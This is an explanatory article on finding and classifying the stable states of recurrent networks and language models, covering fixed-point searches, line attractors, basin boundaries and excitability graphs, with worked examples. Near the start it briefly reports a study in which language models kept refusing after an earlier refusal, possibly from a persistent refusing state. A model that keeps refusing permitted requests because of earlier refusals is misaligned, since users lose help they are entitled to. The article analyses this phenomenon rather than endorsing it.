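# Tracking how a neural network's internal state moves among alternative stable states

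## States, attractors and the meaning of time inside a network

An artificial neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets. The weights usually stay fixed after training, but in many networks the same input can still produce different outputs. These networks carry other numbers forward from each step of their computation to the next, and the effect of an input depends on the values of those numbers when it arrives.

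Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, trained a network of 1,000 units to work as three independent memory switches. Each switch has its own input line, which is silent except for occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. Its output has to hold the sign of the latest pulse until the next one arrives. A pulse of +1 flips a switch that is at −1 and has no effect on one already at +1. Between pulses all three inputs are zero, yet the outputs can rest at any of eight combinations. Only the network's internal state differs among these eight cases, since the weights and input are the same in all of them.

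Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by looking inside them, want to know which state a network is in, when it changes to another and what causes the change. The phrase "alternative stable states" comes from ecology, where it describes systems such as a shallow lake that can stay clear or turbid under the same external conditions.

The question matters in practice for language models. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three openly available models sequences of related questions and recorded which answers were refusals. After a refusal, the next answer was also a refusal about 90% of the time, compared with 30 to 33% after an answer that was not a refusal. This looks like a model stuck in a refusing state, but the order of the questions could also explain it. The researchers had placed similar questions next to each other,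 and a run of similar dangerous questions would draw a run of refusals even from a model with no lasting state. When they shuffled the questions, the link between successive answers weakened, which fits both explanations. Distinguishing between them requires precisely defined terms.

### States and fixed points

The state of a network is the set of numbers that, together with the coming inputs, determine what the network does next. Choosing which numbers to include takes judgement. Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, note that a full description of a brain circuit would include its ion channels, but that neuroscientists often use only the firing of the neurons. This is acceptable as long as the firing is enough to predict how it will change. The same check can be applied to an artificial network. If two runs match on every recorded number, receive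 the same inputs and use no random numbers, but still diverge, the recorded numbers leave out part of the state.

The rule that carries one state to the next is the update map, F. With x(t) for the state at step t and u(t) for the input at that step,

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)).

F includes the network's weights. Applying F repeatedly produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the network passes through. A fixed point is a state x* that F leaves unchanged, so that F(x*, u) = x*. A fixed point may move or vanish under a different input u, so *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) always refers to a fixed point "in u". A slow point is a state that F changes very little, so a trajectory lingers near it without settling there.

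A fixed point can be unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the state, describes whether small disturbances grow or shrink. Each of its eigenvalues is the factor by which one step multiplies a small disturbance along a particular direction. If every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, small disturbances die out and the fixed point is stable. Some papers, including Sussillo and Barak's, use continuous time, where F gives the velocity of the state. A fixed point then has F = 0, and stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part.

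A stable fixed point is the simplest kind of attractor. Khona and Fiete define an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle, a chaotic set, or a continuous line or ring of fixed points.

### One equation with two resting places

Nearly all of this fits into a network with a single unit and no input, which feeds its own output back to itself:

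x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)).

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) proves that zero is the only fixed point of the map tanh(*a*x) for *a* up to 1. For *a* above 1, the map has exactly three fixed points: zero, a positive value and its negative. When *a* = 2, the nonzero fixed points are about +0.96 and −0.96.

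The Jacobian here is one number, the slope a(1 − tanh²(ax)). At zero it equals 2, so a small disturbance doubles at each step and the point is unstable. At ±0.96 it is about 0.17, so a disturbance shrinks to roughly a sixth of its size at each step.

A state that starts at +0.1 moves through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.95 and settles at 0.96. A state that starts at −0.1 takes the same path with the signs reversed. Under the same equation and with no input, the difference between the two states grows from 0.2 to 1.9.

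An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the network ends up at that attractor. In this example, the positive numbers are one basin and the negative numbers are the other. The boundary between two basins is called a separatrix, and here it is the single point zero. Its position determines how large a push the network can recover from. If a push lowers the state from +0.96 by 0.5, to +0.46, the state returns through 0.72, 0.90 and 0.95. A push of 1.0 takes it across the separatrix to −0.04, and it then moves to −0.96 and stays there after the push is over.

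*A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) applies this mechanism in a network unit that mixes its old value with a tanh of its feedback. The paper proves that when the feedback strength is above 1, the unit has two stable points whose basins meet at an unstable one. As the strength rises past 1, the single stable point becomes unstable and two new stable points appear. This is a bifurcation, a change in which an attractor appears, disappears or loses its stability because a weight or an input has shifted.

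When the state has more than one variable, a fixed point between attractors can be a saddle, which attracts along some directions and repels along others. Sussillo and Barak give a two-variable example in continuous time, in which x₁ changes at the rate (1 − x₁²)x₂ and x₂ at the rate x₁/2 − x₂. It has attractors at (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2), and a saddle at the origin, where the Jacobian has eigenvalues of about +0.37 and −1.37. States on one curve, called the separatrix, flow into the saddle. States just to either side of the curve first approach the saddle and then veer off, some to one attractor and some to the other.

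In a system with n variables, a basin boundary, or separatrix, normally has n − 1 dimensions and consists of the states that flow into a saddle or a more complicated set of the saddle type (Crabtree, Georgiou and colleagues, *Generative Learning of Separatrices*, 2026). *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) confirms this in a classic model of memory, with cross-sections in which the saddles lie exactly on the borders of the basins. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) treats saddles as gateways between basins. Saddles are easy to miss because a separatrix usually has no volume, so ordinary runs of a network almost never land on one.

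A network is multistable if it has two or more attractors under the same weights and the same input. The 2021 paper on warming up recurrent networks counts only reachable attractors, meaning those that the network approaches from its starting state under at least one input sequence in a given batch. This restriction is useful because an attractor that no input can lead to has no effect on the network's behaviour.

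Many long-lasting states are not attractors. A metastable state holds a trajectory for a long time, but noise or slow internal change eventually moves it out. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) uses a standard formula from physics for escape through noise, in which the average waiting time grows as e^(ΔU/D), where ΔU is the height of the barrier around the state and D is the strength of the noise. Raising the barrier from five times the noise strength to ten times makes the wait about 150 times longer, so a metastable state can outlast any practical experiment.

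Hysteresis means that a network's state depends on its past inputs as well as its current one. If a slowly changing input drives a network from one attractor to another, reversing the change may not return the network to the first attractor at the same input value, because the second attractor also exists over a range of inputs. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) demonstrates this with one model neuron, whose constant input, or bias, rises from −5 to 0 and then falls again. Where two stable values exist, the one the neuron occupies depends on its previous state.

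### The clocks of a network

So far t has counted steps. In a real network, t might count any of several things, and an attractor under one definition of t implies little about the dynamics under the others.

A recurrent network, the type Sussillo and Barak studied, has connections that lead back into itself. At each step, it uses the same weights to combine a new input with the activity from the previous step. These steps are the natural measure of time, and the activity of the network's units is its state.

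A transformer, the design behind today's language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information between tokens, and then a small network processes each token separately. After the last layer, the transformer outputs a probability for each possible next token.

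The residual stream is the vector that a network carries from layer to layer for each token. Every layer reads from it and adds its own contribution, so the vector after any layer is the sum of the starting vector and all the contributions up to that point.

Farid describes a language model as running on three clocks: layers, training steps and generated tokens. Training steps change the weights, so they are out of scope here. When the weights are fixed, time can also be counted in two other ways. Looped transformers apply one block of layers repeatedly before they produce a token, so each repetition is a step, and in chat systems each conversation turn is a step.

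| Clock | One tick | State | Does the update map stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of a recurrent network | One new input | Activity of all units | Yes, apart from the input |
| Layers of a transformer | One layer | Residual-stream vectors of all tokens | No, each layer has its own weights |
| Loops of a looped transformer | One pass through the repeated block | The same vectors | Yes |
| Generated tokens | One full run of the model and the choice of a token | All the text so far | Yes, but the state keeps growing |
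| Conversation turns | One message and one reply | The transcript | The model does; the user's message changes |

The time scales are nested, since generating one token takes a full run through the layers and one reply contains many tokens. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) distinguishes a "vertical" trajectory, which follows one token up through the layers, from a "horizontal" one, which stays at a fixed layer and follows the newest token as the text grows. Researchers can plot either trajectory, but the two belong to different systems.

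Treating layers as time steps fits the textbook definitions poorly. An attractor is where trajectories end up in the long run, but Farid points out that a language model has only between 6 and about 100 layers. The weights also differ from layer to layer, so a vector that hardly changes between layers 20 and 30 has not settled at a fixed point of any single map. Loops are much closer to the classical case because they apply the same block each time and researchers can in principle run them longer.

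On the token clock, the state includes all the text so far, so it grows with every token and can never return to an earlier value. Language models do fall into repeating the same phrase, but as Farid notes, calling this an attractor can only be a claim about the most recent tokens, which are part of the state. A single residual-stream vector is an even smaller part.

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so its internal state does not carry over from one conversation turn to the next. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how chat interfaces create the impression of continuity by feeding the earlier conversation back in or by attaching a separate memory. Anything that persists across turns must be carried by that text. If a model stays in a refusing state for ten turns, the earlier refusals in its input keep it there.

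### Three tests for an alternative stable state

Khona and Fiete list several signs of real attractors in brain circuits. The activity should stay close to a small set of states and return there quickly after a disturbance, and the set should remain when the input that selected one of its states is removed. These ideas suggest three tests for the claim that a network has alternative stable states. Persistence means the state lasts well beyond the time the network needs to respond to an input. Return means the state recovers from a small push. Coexistence means at least one other state passes the same two tests under the same input.

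The map tanh(2x) passes all three. With the 2 changed to a 1, the system drifts slowly toward zero. A start at +0.1 takes 15 steps to fall to 0.095 and about 450 to reach 0.05, and a start at −0.1 rises toward zero just as slowly. A recording of twenty or thirty steps would therefore seem to show two persistent, coexisting states of opposite sign under identical conditions. A push shows that the state at +0.1 is not stable. If it is moved from 0.100 to 0.090, it is at 0.087 fifteen steps later, with no tendency to return. In tanh(2x), a push of the same size away from +0.96 shrinks to less than a hundredth of its original size in three steps. Grohs and Trödler's proof also covers the case a = 1, where every start converges to zero, the only attractor.

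Ecologists also have trouble telling slow transients from stable states. Fukami and Nakajima (2011), in *Community assembly*, simulated plant communities with the same 30 species and identical ground, but with seeds arriving in different orders. In versions of the model without feedback between plants and soil, only one stable state exists, yet the differences between communities faded slowly. Two versions that differed only in death rate ended with equally varied communities, but that variety differed between the versions until about generation 150. Fukami and Nakajima call such conditions alternative transient states. Arroyo-Esquivel, Hastings and Baskett (2022), in *Characterizing Long Transients in Consumer–Resource Systems With Group Defense*, also note that long transients can resemble alternative stable states for a prolonged period. A state's duration alone is therefore weak evidence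 that it is stable.

A system's states can form separate clusters even if it has only one attractor under each input. In the system x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + 0.8u(t), suppose the input u alternates between +1 and −1 every fifty steps. The states form two tight clusters, at +1 and −1, and the system stays in each for dozens of steps. A perturbation of 0.5 also dies out, shrinking to 0.1, then 0.02, then 0.004. But if the input is held at +1 and the system starts at −1, it leaves that cluster and moves to 0.6, 0.92 and 0.98. The two clusters therefore reflect the two input values, and the system fails the coexistence test, which requires both states to be stable under the same input.

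*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which studies language models that receive their own output as input, warns that a cluster that looks stable in an undisturbed run may instead be an artefact of sampling or of the prompt template. Counting states by eye is no more reliable. According to *Alternate states and intermingledness in complex high-dimensional systems* (2026), researchers who run large simulations often judge for themselves which state a system has settled into, based on a couple of representative runs. Stricter criteria can rule out most reported cases. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* cites a review of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh waters, very few of which met the formal requirements.

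These tests do not always give clear-cut results. Whether a state counts as persistent depends on how long one watches. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Farid calculated the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, at which half of the repetition loops would survive. The median was 0.67 for one further cycle of the loop and 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. At a temperature between the two, the typical loop passes a short test and fails a long one, which makes it metastable. Whether a state returns after a push depends on the direction of the push. On a continuous attractor, such as a line of resting places, the state recovers from a push across the line but keeps any displacement along it. Khona and Fiete describe how noise then adds up to a slow drift along the line, which a careless observer could mistake for instability.

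A recording is enough to test for persistence. Testing for return requires altering the state during a run, and testing for coexistence requires runs that start from different states under the same input. Researchers cannot return a lake to an earlier state and run it again, and Khona and Fiete call it impossible to isolate a brain circuit completely from its surroundings. With an artificial network, a researcher can do all three tests by saving the state, overwriting part of it and running the same input again as often as needed. The main difficulties are saving the whole state and finding an input that stays constant long enough for the tests to be meaningful.

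## Finding the stable states

The simplest way to look for stable states is to hold a network's input constant, start it somewhere and wait until it stops moving. Sussillo and Barak point out that this finds attractors but never saddles. Running the dynamics backwards finds points that repel in every direction, but it also misses saddles. Their own method, published in 2013 and still in use in 2026, searches the space of states for places where the network would hardly move, rather than following the network's movement.

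### The search, step by step

The researcher first fixes the input at some value u, often zero, so that the network has a single update map. For any state x, the quantity

q(x) = ½‖F(x, u) − x‖²

is half the squared distance that one step would carry the network away from x. It is zero at a fixed point and small at a slow point. In continuous time, where F is already the velocity, q is simply ½‖F(x)‖².

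An optimisation routine then adjusts a starting state in small steps to reduce q, keeping the weights and input fixed. It uses the gradient of q, which is (J − I)ᵀ(F(x, u) − x), where J is the Jacobian and I is the identity matrix.

Minimising q, which measures how far the state moves in one step, can lead to a different fixed point than running the network. For example, running the one-unit network x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)) from 0.3 leads to the attractor at 0.96. Minimising q from 0.3 leads to the unstable fixed point at 0, because q falls in that direction. Minimising q leads to 0.96 from starting points above about 0.44, and to −0.96 from those below about −0.44.

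The result depends on the starting state, so the routine has to run many times. Sussillo and Barak start it from states that the network visited while doing its task, because these are likely to lie near the points that matter for it. For their network of three memory switches, they drove the network through the transitions between its eight memories and picked 600 of the visited states at random.

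Many runs end at the same point, so the next step is to merge duplicates. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), which uses the same method, groups solutions by the distance between them and accepts a point only if q is below 10⁻¹⁰. Sussillo and Barak's 600 runs yielded 26 distinct fixed points.

Finally, the researcher computes the Jacobian at each point and sorts the points by their eigenvalues. In the memory network, eight points were stable, one for each combination of the three switches. Another sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction. The last two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. Training produced this arrangement without anyone designing it.

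A run can also end where q is small but not zero, because the gradient vanishes wherever (J − I)ᵀ maps the remaining movement to zero, as well as at fixed points. Sussillo and Barak call such a place a ghost. Ghosts often remain where a bifurcation has just removed a pair of fixed points. In the one-unit network, the lower attractor disappears once a constant input exceeds about 0.53. With an input of 0.55, so that x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + 0.55), q still has a local minimum of about 0.00004 near −0.72. A state that starts at −0.96 spends 15 steps between −0.79 and −0.63, crosses zero at step 26, and reaches 0.97 two steps later. A recording of this trajectory would show the state staying in a narrow range and then switching abruptly, although the input never changed and the network has only one attractor.

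Researchers choose the threshold that separates fixed points from slow ones. *JEDI* (2026), which infers a network's dynamics from recorded activity, sets its speed tolerance at 10⁻¹⁵ for a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from the motor cortex. Several studies below use a threshold of 10⁻⁸ on q. With q defined as above, this allows the state to move up to 0.00014 per step, or 0.14 over 1,000 steps. In the map tanh(x), whose only attractor is zero, every state between about −0.075 and +0.075 would meet this threshold, and nearly all of them have an eigenvalue just below 1. A search that stopped as soon as q fell below the threshold would therefore return a whole line of stable points, even though the system has only one.

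### From a list of points to a moving state

Once the fixed points are located, a researcher can describe a run as movement from near one fixed point to near another. Close to a fixed point x*, the displacement d = x − x* follows a linear rule, d(t+1) ≈ J d(t), plus the effect of any input, where J is the Jacobian of the network's update at x*.

In the memory network, Sussillo and Barak repeated one transition between two memories, raising the strength of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew stronger, the trajectory passed closer to a saddle and finally ended at the new attractor. The saddle therefore lies on the path between the two memories, at the boundary between their basins.

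Labelling each moment by the fixed point nearest the network's state is convenient but unreliable. If the update rule is x → tanh(2x), a state of 0.3 is closer to the unstable point at 0 than to the stable point near 0.96, yet it converges to 0.96. It is safer to hold the input constant, run the network from each state and record which attractor it reaches.

Sussillo and Barak tested how much of a network's behaviour the slow points capture, using a 100-unit network that outputs the average of the last two input pulses. They replaced the network with a series of linear systems, at each moment using the one for the nearest of 2,000 slow points. When a new pulse arrives, the network has to store its value and move the previous value into the older one's place. The mean squared difference between the linear version and the original network was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving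 the previous one.

### A line instead of two states

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the method to networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is positive or negative. They trained plain ("vanilla") recurrent networks and three other kinds, the LSTM, GRU and UGRNN, which have gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. They used 50,000 movie reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

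With the input set to zero, the search found about 500 near-fixed points for each architecture, spread along a single curve, rather than the two attractors one might expect in a network with two possible answers. A search with more starting points would presumably find more points on the same curve, so the number 500 has little meaning in itself.

The state's position along the curve is a running tally of positive and negative words. Words such as "amazing" push the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it. When the researchers started a network from a randomly chosen state it had previously visited and gave it no input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps.

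The eigenvalues show how long the tally lasts. Maheswaranathan and colleagues convert an eigenvalue λ into a time constant, τ = |1/ln|λ||, measured in tokens, so λ = 0.999 gives about 1,000 tokens. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 tokens and the next two of roughly 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so the tally lasts through a whole review while most other information fades.

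These networks thus have a continuum of lasting states, which approximates a continuous attractor, rather than separate "positive" and "negative" states to switch between. The output layer turns a continuous quantity into one of two labels.

The linear description predicted the next state with an error of about 10%, but the errors built up over many steps, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. Maheswaranathan and colleagues attribute the drop to the approximation, because a linear model trained from the start did only about 3% worse than the LSTM. The mechanism was also not quite universal, since the vanilla network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

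A tally also ignores word order. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020), shuffling the words of Yelp reviews reduced a GRU's accuracy by about 4%, so the network was using word order. The researchers looked for words that change how the network responds to its next input, and found several, including "not" and "extremely". Each pushes the state off the line, and it relaxes back over 5 to 10 steps. During that time, "not" makes a following "bad" count as less negative, and "extremely" strengthens whatever follows it.

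These excursions lie outside the two directions that account for most of the variation in the state, so the usual two-dimensional plots do not show them. But when Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added such effects to a simple word-counting model, the model recovered more than 90% of the recurrent network's advantage. Having just read "not" changes how the network behaves, but this condition is a short transient, so a list of fixed points would not include it.

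### What a small change of weights does to a line

The state does not drift on a perfect continuous attractor, as *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) defines it. This requires an eigenvalue along the attractor of exactly 1 in discrete time, or exactly 0 in continuous time. Almost any change in the weights shifts this eigenvalue.

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two units that suppress each other. With the strength of suppression written as w, the activities change at the rates

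dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − w·x₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − w·x₁).

At w = 1, the fixed points form a line segment where x₁ + x₂ = 1 and neither activity is negative. The eigenvalues are −2 across this line and 0 along it. At w = 1.01, the eigenvalue along the line at its midpoint is +0.01, so the midpoint is a saddle and the state drifts to one of two attractors, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). At w = 0.99, that eigenvalue is −0.01, and every state drifts to a single attractor at the midpoint. A 1% change in the weights therefore changes the number of stable states from infinitely many to one or two.

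Over a short time, though, the three versions behave almost identically. The state returns to the line with a time constant of about 0.5 units and drifts along it with a time constant of about 100 units. Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Fenichel to show that this holds generally. If the line or ring of fixed points is bounded, the dynamics are smooth enough and the pull towards it is strong everywhere, a sufficiently small change leaves a slow manifold. This is a nearby curve or surface of the same shape that still attracts the state, but the state drifts slowly along it. After a time t, the stored value has shifted on average by no more than t times the highest speed on the manifold. For w = 1.01 that speed is about 0.007, so the average shift after ten units of time is at most about 0.07.

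Rings break up in the same way. In a six-neuron model of how a fruit fly keeps track of its heading, random changes to the weights replaced the ring of fixed points with 2 to 12 isolated ones. The number depended on the direction of the change, not its size.

Ságodi and colleagues also trained vanilla, LSTM and GRU networks with 64, 128 or 256 units to remember or update an angle. All the solutions had a ring along which the network's state moved slowly, usually with stable points and saddles alternating around it. Networks with different numbers of fixed points could perform equally well over the 256 steps used in training, but in the long run those with fewer stable points made larger errors, because each stored angle drifts to the nearest stable one.

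Sussillo and Barak had seen something similar in the network that averages two pulses. The network stored its two values on a nearly flat surface of slow points containing only two true fixed points. After they added random noise to the weights, the surface stayed in roughly the same place, but the network's state moved faster along it. The mean squared error remained below 0.01.

A search can thus find attractors that pass all three tests but contribute little to how the network performs its task. The speed of the network's state between the attractors is as informative as their number. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports both for networks in which the pooled activity of the units scales down each unit's response. On a task of remembering a target's direction, most of the fixed points were marginal, neither clearly stable nor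 clearly unstable along the manifold. The highest speed was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. By the bound above, a network with a highest speed of 10⁻⁴ would lose at most 0.01 over 100 units of time.

### Seven clusters and fewer attractors

Training a network to sort requests into categories produces a different arrangement of stable states. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained recurrent networks on SNIPS, a set of 14,484 requests to a voice assistant. Each request has one of seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The network reads the request word by word, and its final state determines which intent it predicts.

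The final states formed seven clear clusters, with a silhouette score above 0.75 (the score measures how well clusters are separated and has a maximum of 1). Searches from more than 25,000 visited states, with the input at zero, found only three to five attractors, fewer than the seven expected if each cluster had its own.

| Network | Intents | Attractors | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
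|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, 10 units | 7 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla, 16 units | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 7 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The attractors coexist under one input, so these networks are multistable in the strict sense. But if the search was complete, at least four of the seven clusters in the 16-unit GRU have no attractor of their own. This is possible because the network gives its answer right after the last word, so two clusters could form on the way to the same attractor and would merge if the network kept running. Alternatively, the search may have missed some attractors, or the extra clusters may be stable only while words are arriving. Running the network on zero input after each request would show whether the seven clusters merge into three. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues leave the role of the fixed points and their basins to future work.

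The extended study, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, shows that clusters can also be poor predictors of a network's answers. It adds ATIS, a set of airline enquiries in which almost 74% of the examples have the same intent. A 64-unit GRU classified 93.7% of the test requests correctly, but most of the rare intents ran together in one dense region. Enquiries about flight numbers formed a fairly distinct cluster, with a silhouette score of 0.56, but their F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was only 0.40 because the output weights for that intent pointed in the wrong direction. Enquiries about aircraft overlapped with their neighbours, with a silhouette score of −0.13, yet reached an F1 score of 0.71.

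### When a complete list is possible

An ordinary search gives only a minimum number of fixed points. For tanh(2x), a researcher whose starting points all lay above 0.44 would find one of the three fixed points and miss the other two. In a large network, a search that starts from visited states can easily miss an attractor that the test inputs never bring the network near. A run can also get stuck at a ghost before it reaches a fixed point.

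For some networks, researchers can list every state at which movement stops. A piecewise-linear unit, such as the common ReLU, outputs zero below a threshold, and above it the output rises in a straight line. If each of N units is either off or on, there are 2ᴺ combinations, and within each one the network follows a linear rule. Setting the movement to zero gives a system of linear equations, which normally has one solution. The researcher then checks whether the units assumed to be on or off are so in that solution. Most solutions fail this check, and *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) calls them "virtual". With 100 units, there would be about 10³⁰ systems to solve.

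Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, prove that the number of regions is far smaller if the matrix of recurrent weights has a low rank R. The recurrent connections then carry only R independent combinations of activity, so the dynamics stay in a space of R dimensions. Each unit's threshold cuts that space in two. When R is 2, the thresholds are lines in a plane, and N lines divide a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions. With 100 units, there are at most 5,051 regions, each requiring the solution of two equations. In general, the number of regions grows no faster than Nᴿ, which is polynomial in N for a fixed R.

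Pals and colleagues tested an exact method for finding fixed points on a rank-2 network trained to hold one of eight angles. The network's dynamics resembled a ring attractor, and the method found 17 separate fixed points. They compared the method with an approximate search for piecewise-linear networks, allowing both the same number of matrix inversions. Over 20 runs, the approximate search generally failed to find all 17 points.

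The exact method needs much more computation as the rank rises. At rank 5, a network of 100 units can have up to 79 million regions. Pals and colleagues note that the approximate search can be faster for some networks. Neither method applies directly to the LSTMs and GRUs in the sentiment and intent studies, whose units use smooth activation functions.

### What the search takes for granted

Searching for fixed points requires the update map and its derivatives, which are available for a trained network. With brain recordings, researchers first have to fit a model, and any fixed points they find are fixed points of that model. *JEDI* therefore includes a test on a trained network, where the inferred fixed points can be compared with the true ones.

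The points also depend on the constant input the researcher chooses. Zero is a natural choice for the memory network, whose inputs are zero most of the time. It is less natural for text, where every step brings another word. Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated their linearisation with the average word vector instead of zero and got the same results, but this was a weak check because that vector is so close to zero.

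Noise can move the resting points. In the one-unit network, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 inside the tanh lowers the average resting value from 0.96 to about 0.93, because the curve flattens near 1 and upward fluctuations raise the output less than downward ones lower it. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) examines such shifts in networks trained with noise and adds a correction for the noise to q. Searching with q without this correction gives the wrong resting points for the noisy network.

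Sorting fixed points by their eigenvalues relies on the Hartman–Grobman theorem, by which a system near a hyperbolic fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation. A fixed point of a map is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. Without this condition, the linear approximation may not determine stability. For example, the maps tanh(x) and sinh(x) both have a fixed point at zero with a slope of 1, so their linear approximations there are identical, but states near zero move toward it under tanh and away from it under sinh.

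A perfect line attractor always violates the condition. An approximate one may satisfy it, but eigenvalues of 0.9999 and 1.0001 are hard to tell apart numerically and behave almost identically over 100 steps. The theorem is also local, and it doesn't specify how large the region is where the linear approximation holds. It doesn't cover slow points, for which Sussillo and Barak require the linear term to outweigh both the leftover drift and the curvature. This holds only far enough from the point that the drift is negligible, but close enough that the curvature is negligible too.

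A fixed-point search does not find attractors in which the state keeps moving. The map x(t+1) = tanh(−2x(t)) settles into alternating between +0.96 and −0.96, but its only fixed point is the unstable one at zero. Sussillo and Barak had this problem with a 200-unit network that produces sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a constant input. For every frequency, the search found an unstable fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state traced, so counting only stable fixed points would have missed all of these loops. The unstable point's eigenvalues still closely predicted the frequency of the wave.

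## Mapping the routes and boundaries between states

A list of attractors doesn't show which pushes move a network from one to another. In the one-unit network x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)), this is obvious because a push can only go up or down and the boundary is a single point. The state of a 500-unit network can be pushed in 500 independent directions, and a much smaller push reaches a boundary in some directions than in others. An input also can't push the state in every direction, because its connection weights determine which way the state moves.

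Networks with the same attractors can also have different boundaries. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) trained small piecewise-linear networks on Sussillo and Barak's memory-switch task, then simplified and retrained them. In a tidy solution, every fixed point has coordinates −1, 0 or +1, with the attractors at the corners and the saddles between them. The most compact networks had their attractors at the expected corners but lacked many of the expected saddles. They had only about 55% of them in the two-switch task and 41% in the three-switch task.

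### Turning a network into a graph

Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, represent a network as a graph. The nodes are its attractors, and an arrow from one node to another means that a push can move the network from the first attractor to the second. Their test case was the two-bit flip-flop task, in which the network has to hold one of four outputs: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1). At each step the input is zero with probability 0.9. Otherwise a pulse of +1 or −1 arrives on one of the two input lines. Eight of the 20 combinations of output and input require a switch, and each switch flips one bit, so the graph needs eight arrows. The other four possible arrows, which would flip both bits at once, are unwanted.

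Each arrow from one attractor to another has an excitability threshold, which is the distance from the first attractor to the nearest point in the second's basin. A shorter push cannot cause that switch. The network is therefore sure to return to an attractor after any push shorter than the smallest threshold among that attractor's outgoing arrows. The threshold from attractor A to attractor B can differ from the threshold from B to A, since the boundary may lie closer to one of them.

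To estimate the thresholds, the researcher first locates the attractors at zero input with a fixed-point search. Then, using a recording of the network doing its task, the researcher subtracts the state just before each pulse from the state just after it to get the jump the pulse caused. The researcher then runs a principal component analysis on the jumps near each attractor to find the few directions in which they vary most.

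The researcher lays a grid of points along these directions, centred on the attractor and wide enough to cover the observed jumps. The network then runs from each grid point with zero input until it settles, which shows which attractor's basin the point is in. The estimated threshold for switching to another basin is the distance from the attractor to the nearest grid point in that basin. This threshold applies to the kinds of pushes that inputs deliver, so it can be well above the shortest distance to that basin in the full state space.

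A basin may come close to an attractor only in a thin sliver that inputs rarely hit. Ceni and colleagues therefore also compute ν, the share of the grid points leaving the attractor that end up at a given destination, and combine the two numbers into an effective excitability:

β = ν/δ,

where δ is the estimated threshold. Suppose that 400 points on a grid leave attractor A. If 300 of them go to B, the nearest from a distance of 0.5, then β is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. If the other 100 go to C, the nearest from a distance of 1, then β is only 0.25. The value depends on how wide the researcher makes the grid, so it is more useful for comparing arrows within a network than as an absolute measure.

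### Thresholds in hand-built and trained networks

Ceni and colleagues checked the method on a network of two tanh neurons they had designed by hand. Each neuron excites itself strongly and the other weakly, so the states in which both have the same sign, near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have larger basins than the mixed states near (0.97, −0.97) and (−0.97, 0.97). Using the grid, they found that moving from a mixed state to a same-sign state takes a push of at least 0.49, and the reverse takes at least 1.39. Moving directly between the two same-sign states takes at least 1.42.

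The task requires the switch with a threshold of 1.39 and rules out the one with a threshold of 1.42, although the thresholds are almost equal. The direction of the pulses determines which switch occurs. If we ignore the weak coupling, a pulse u changes a neuron with value p by tanh(3p + 6u) − tanh(3p). A pulse of −1 changes a neuron at +1 by −1.99, while a pulse of +1 changes it by less than 0.01. One pulse therefore switches one neuron and leaves the other almost unchanged.

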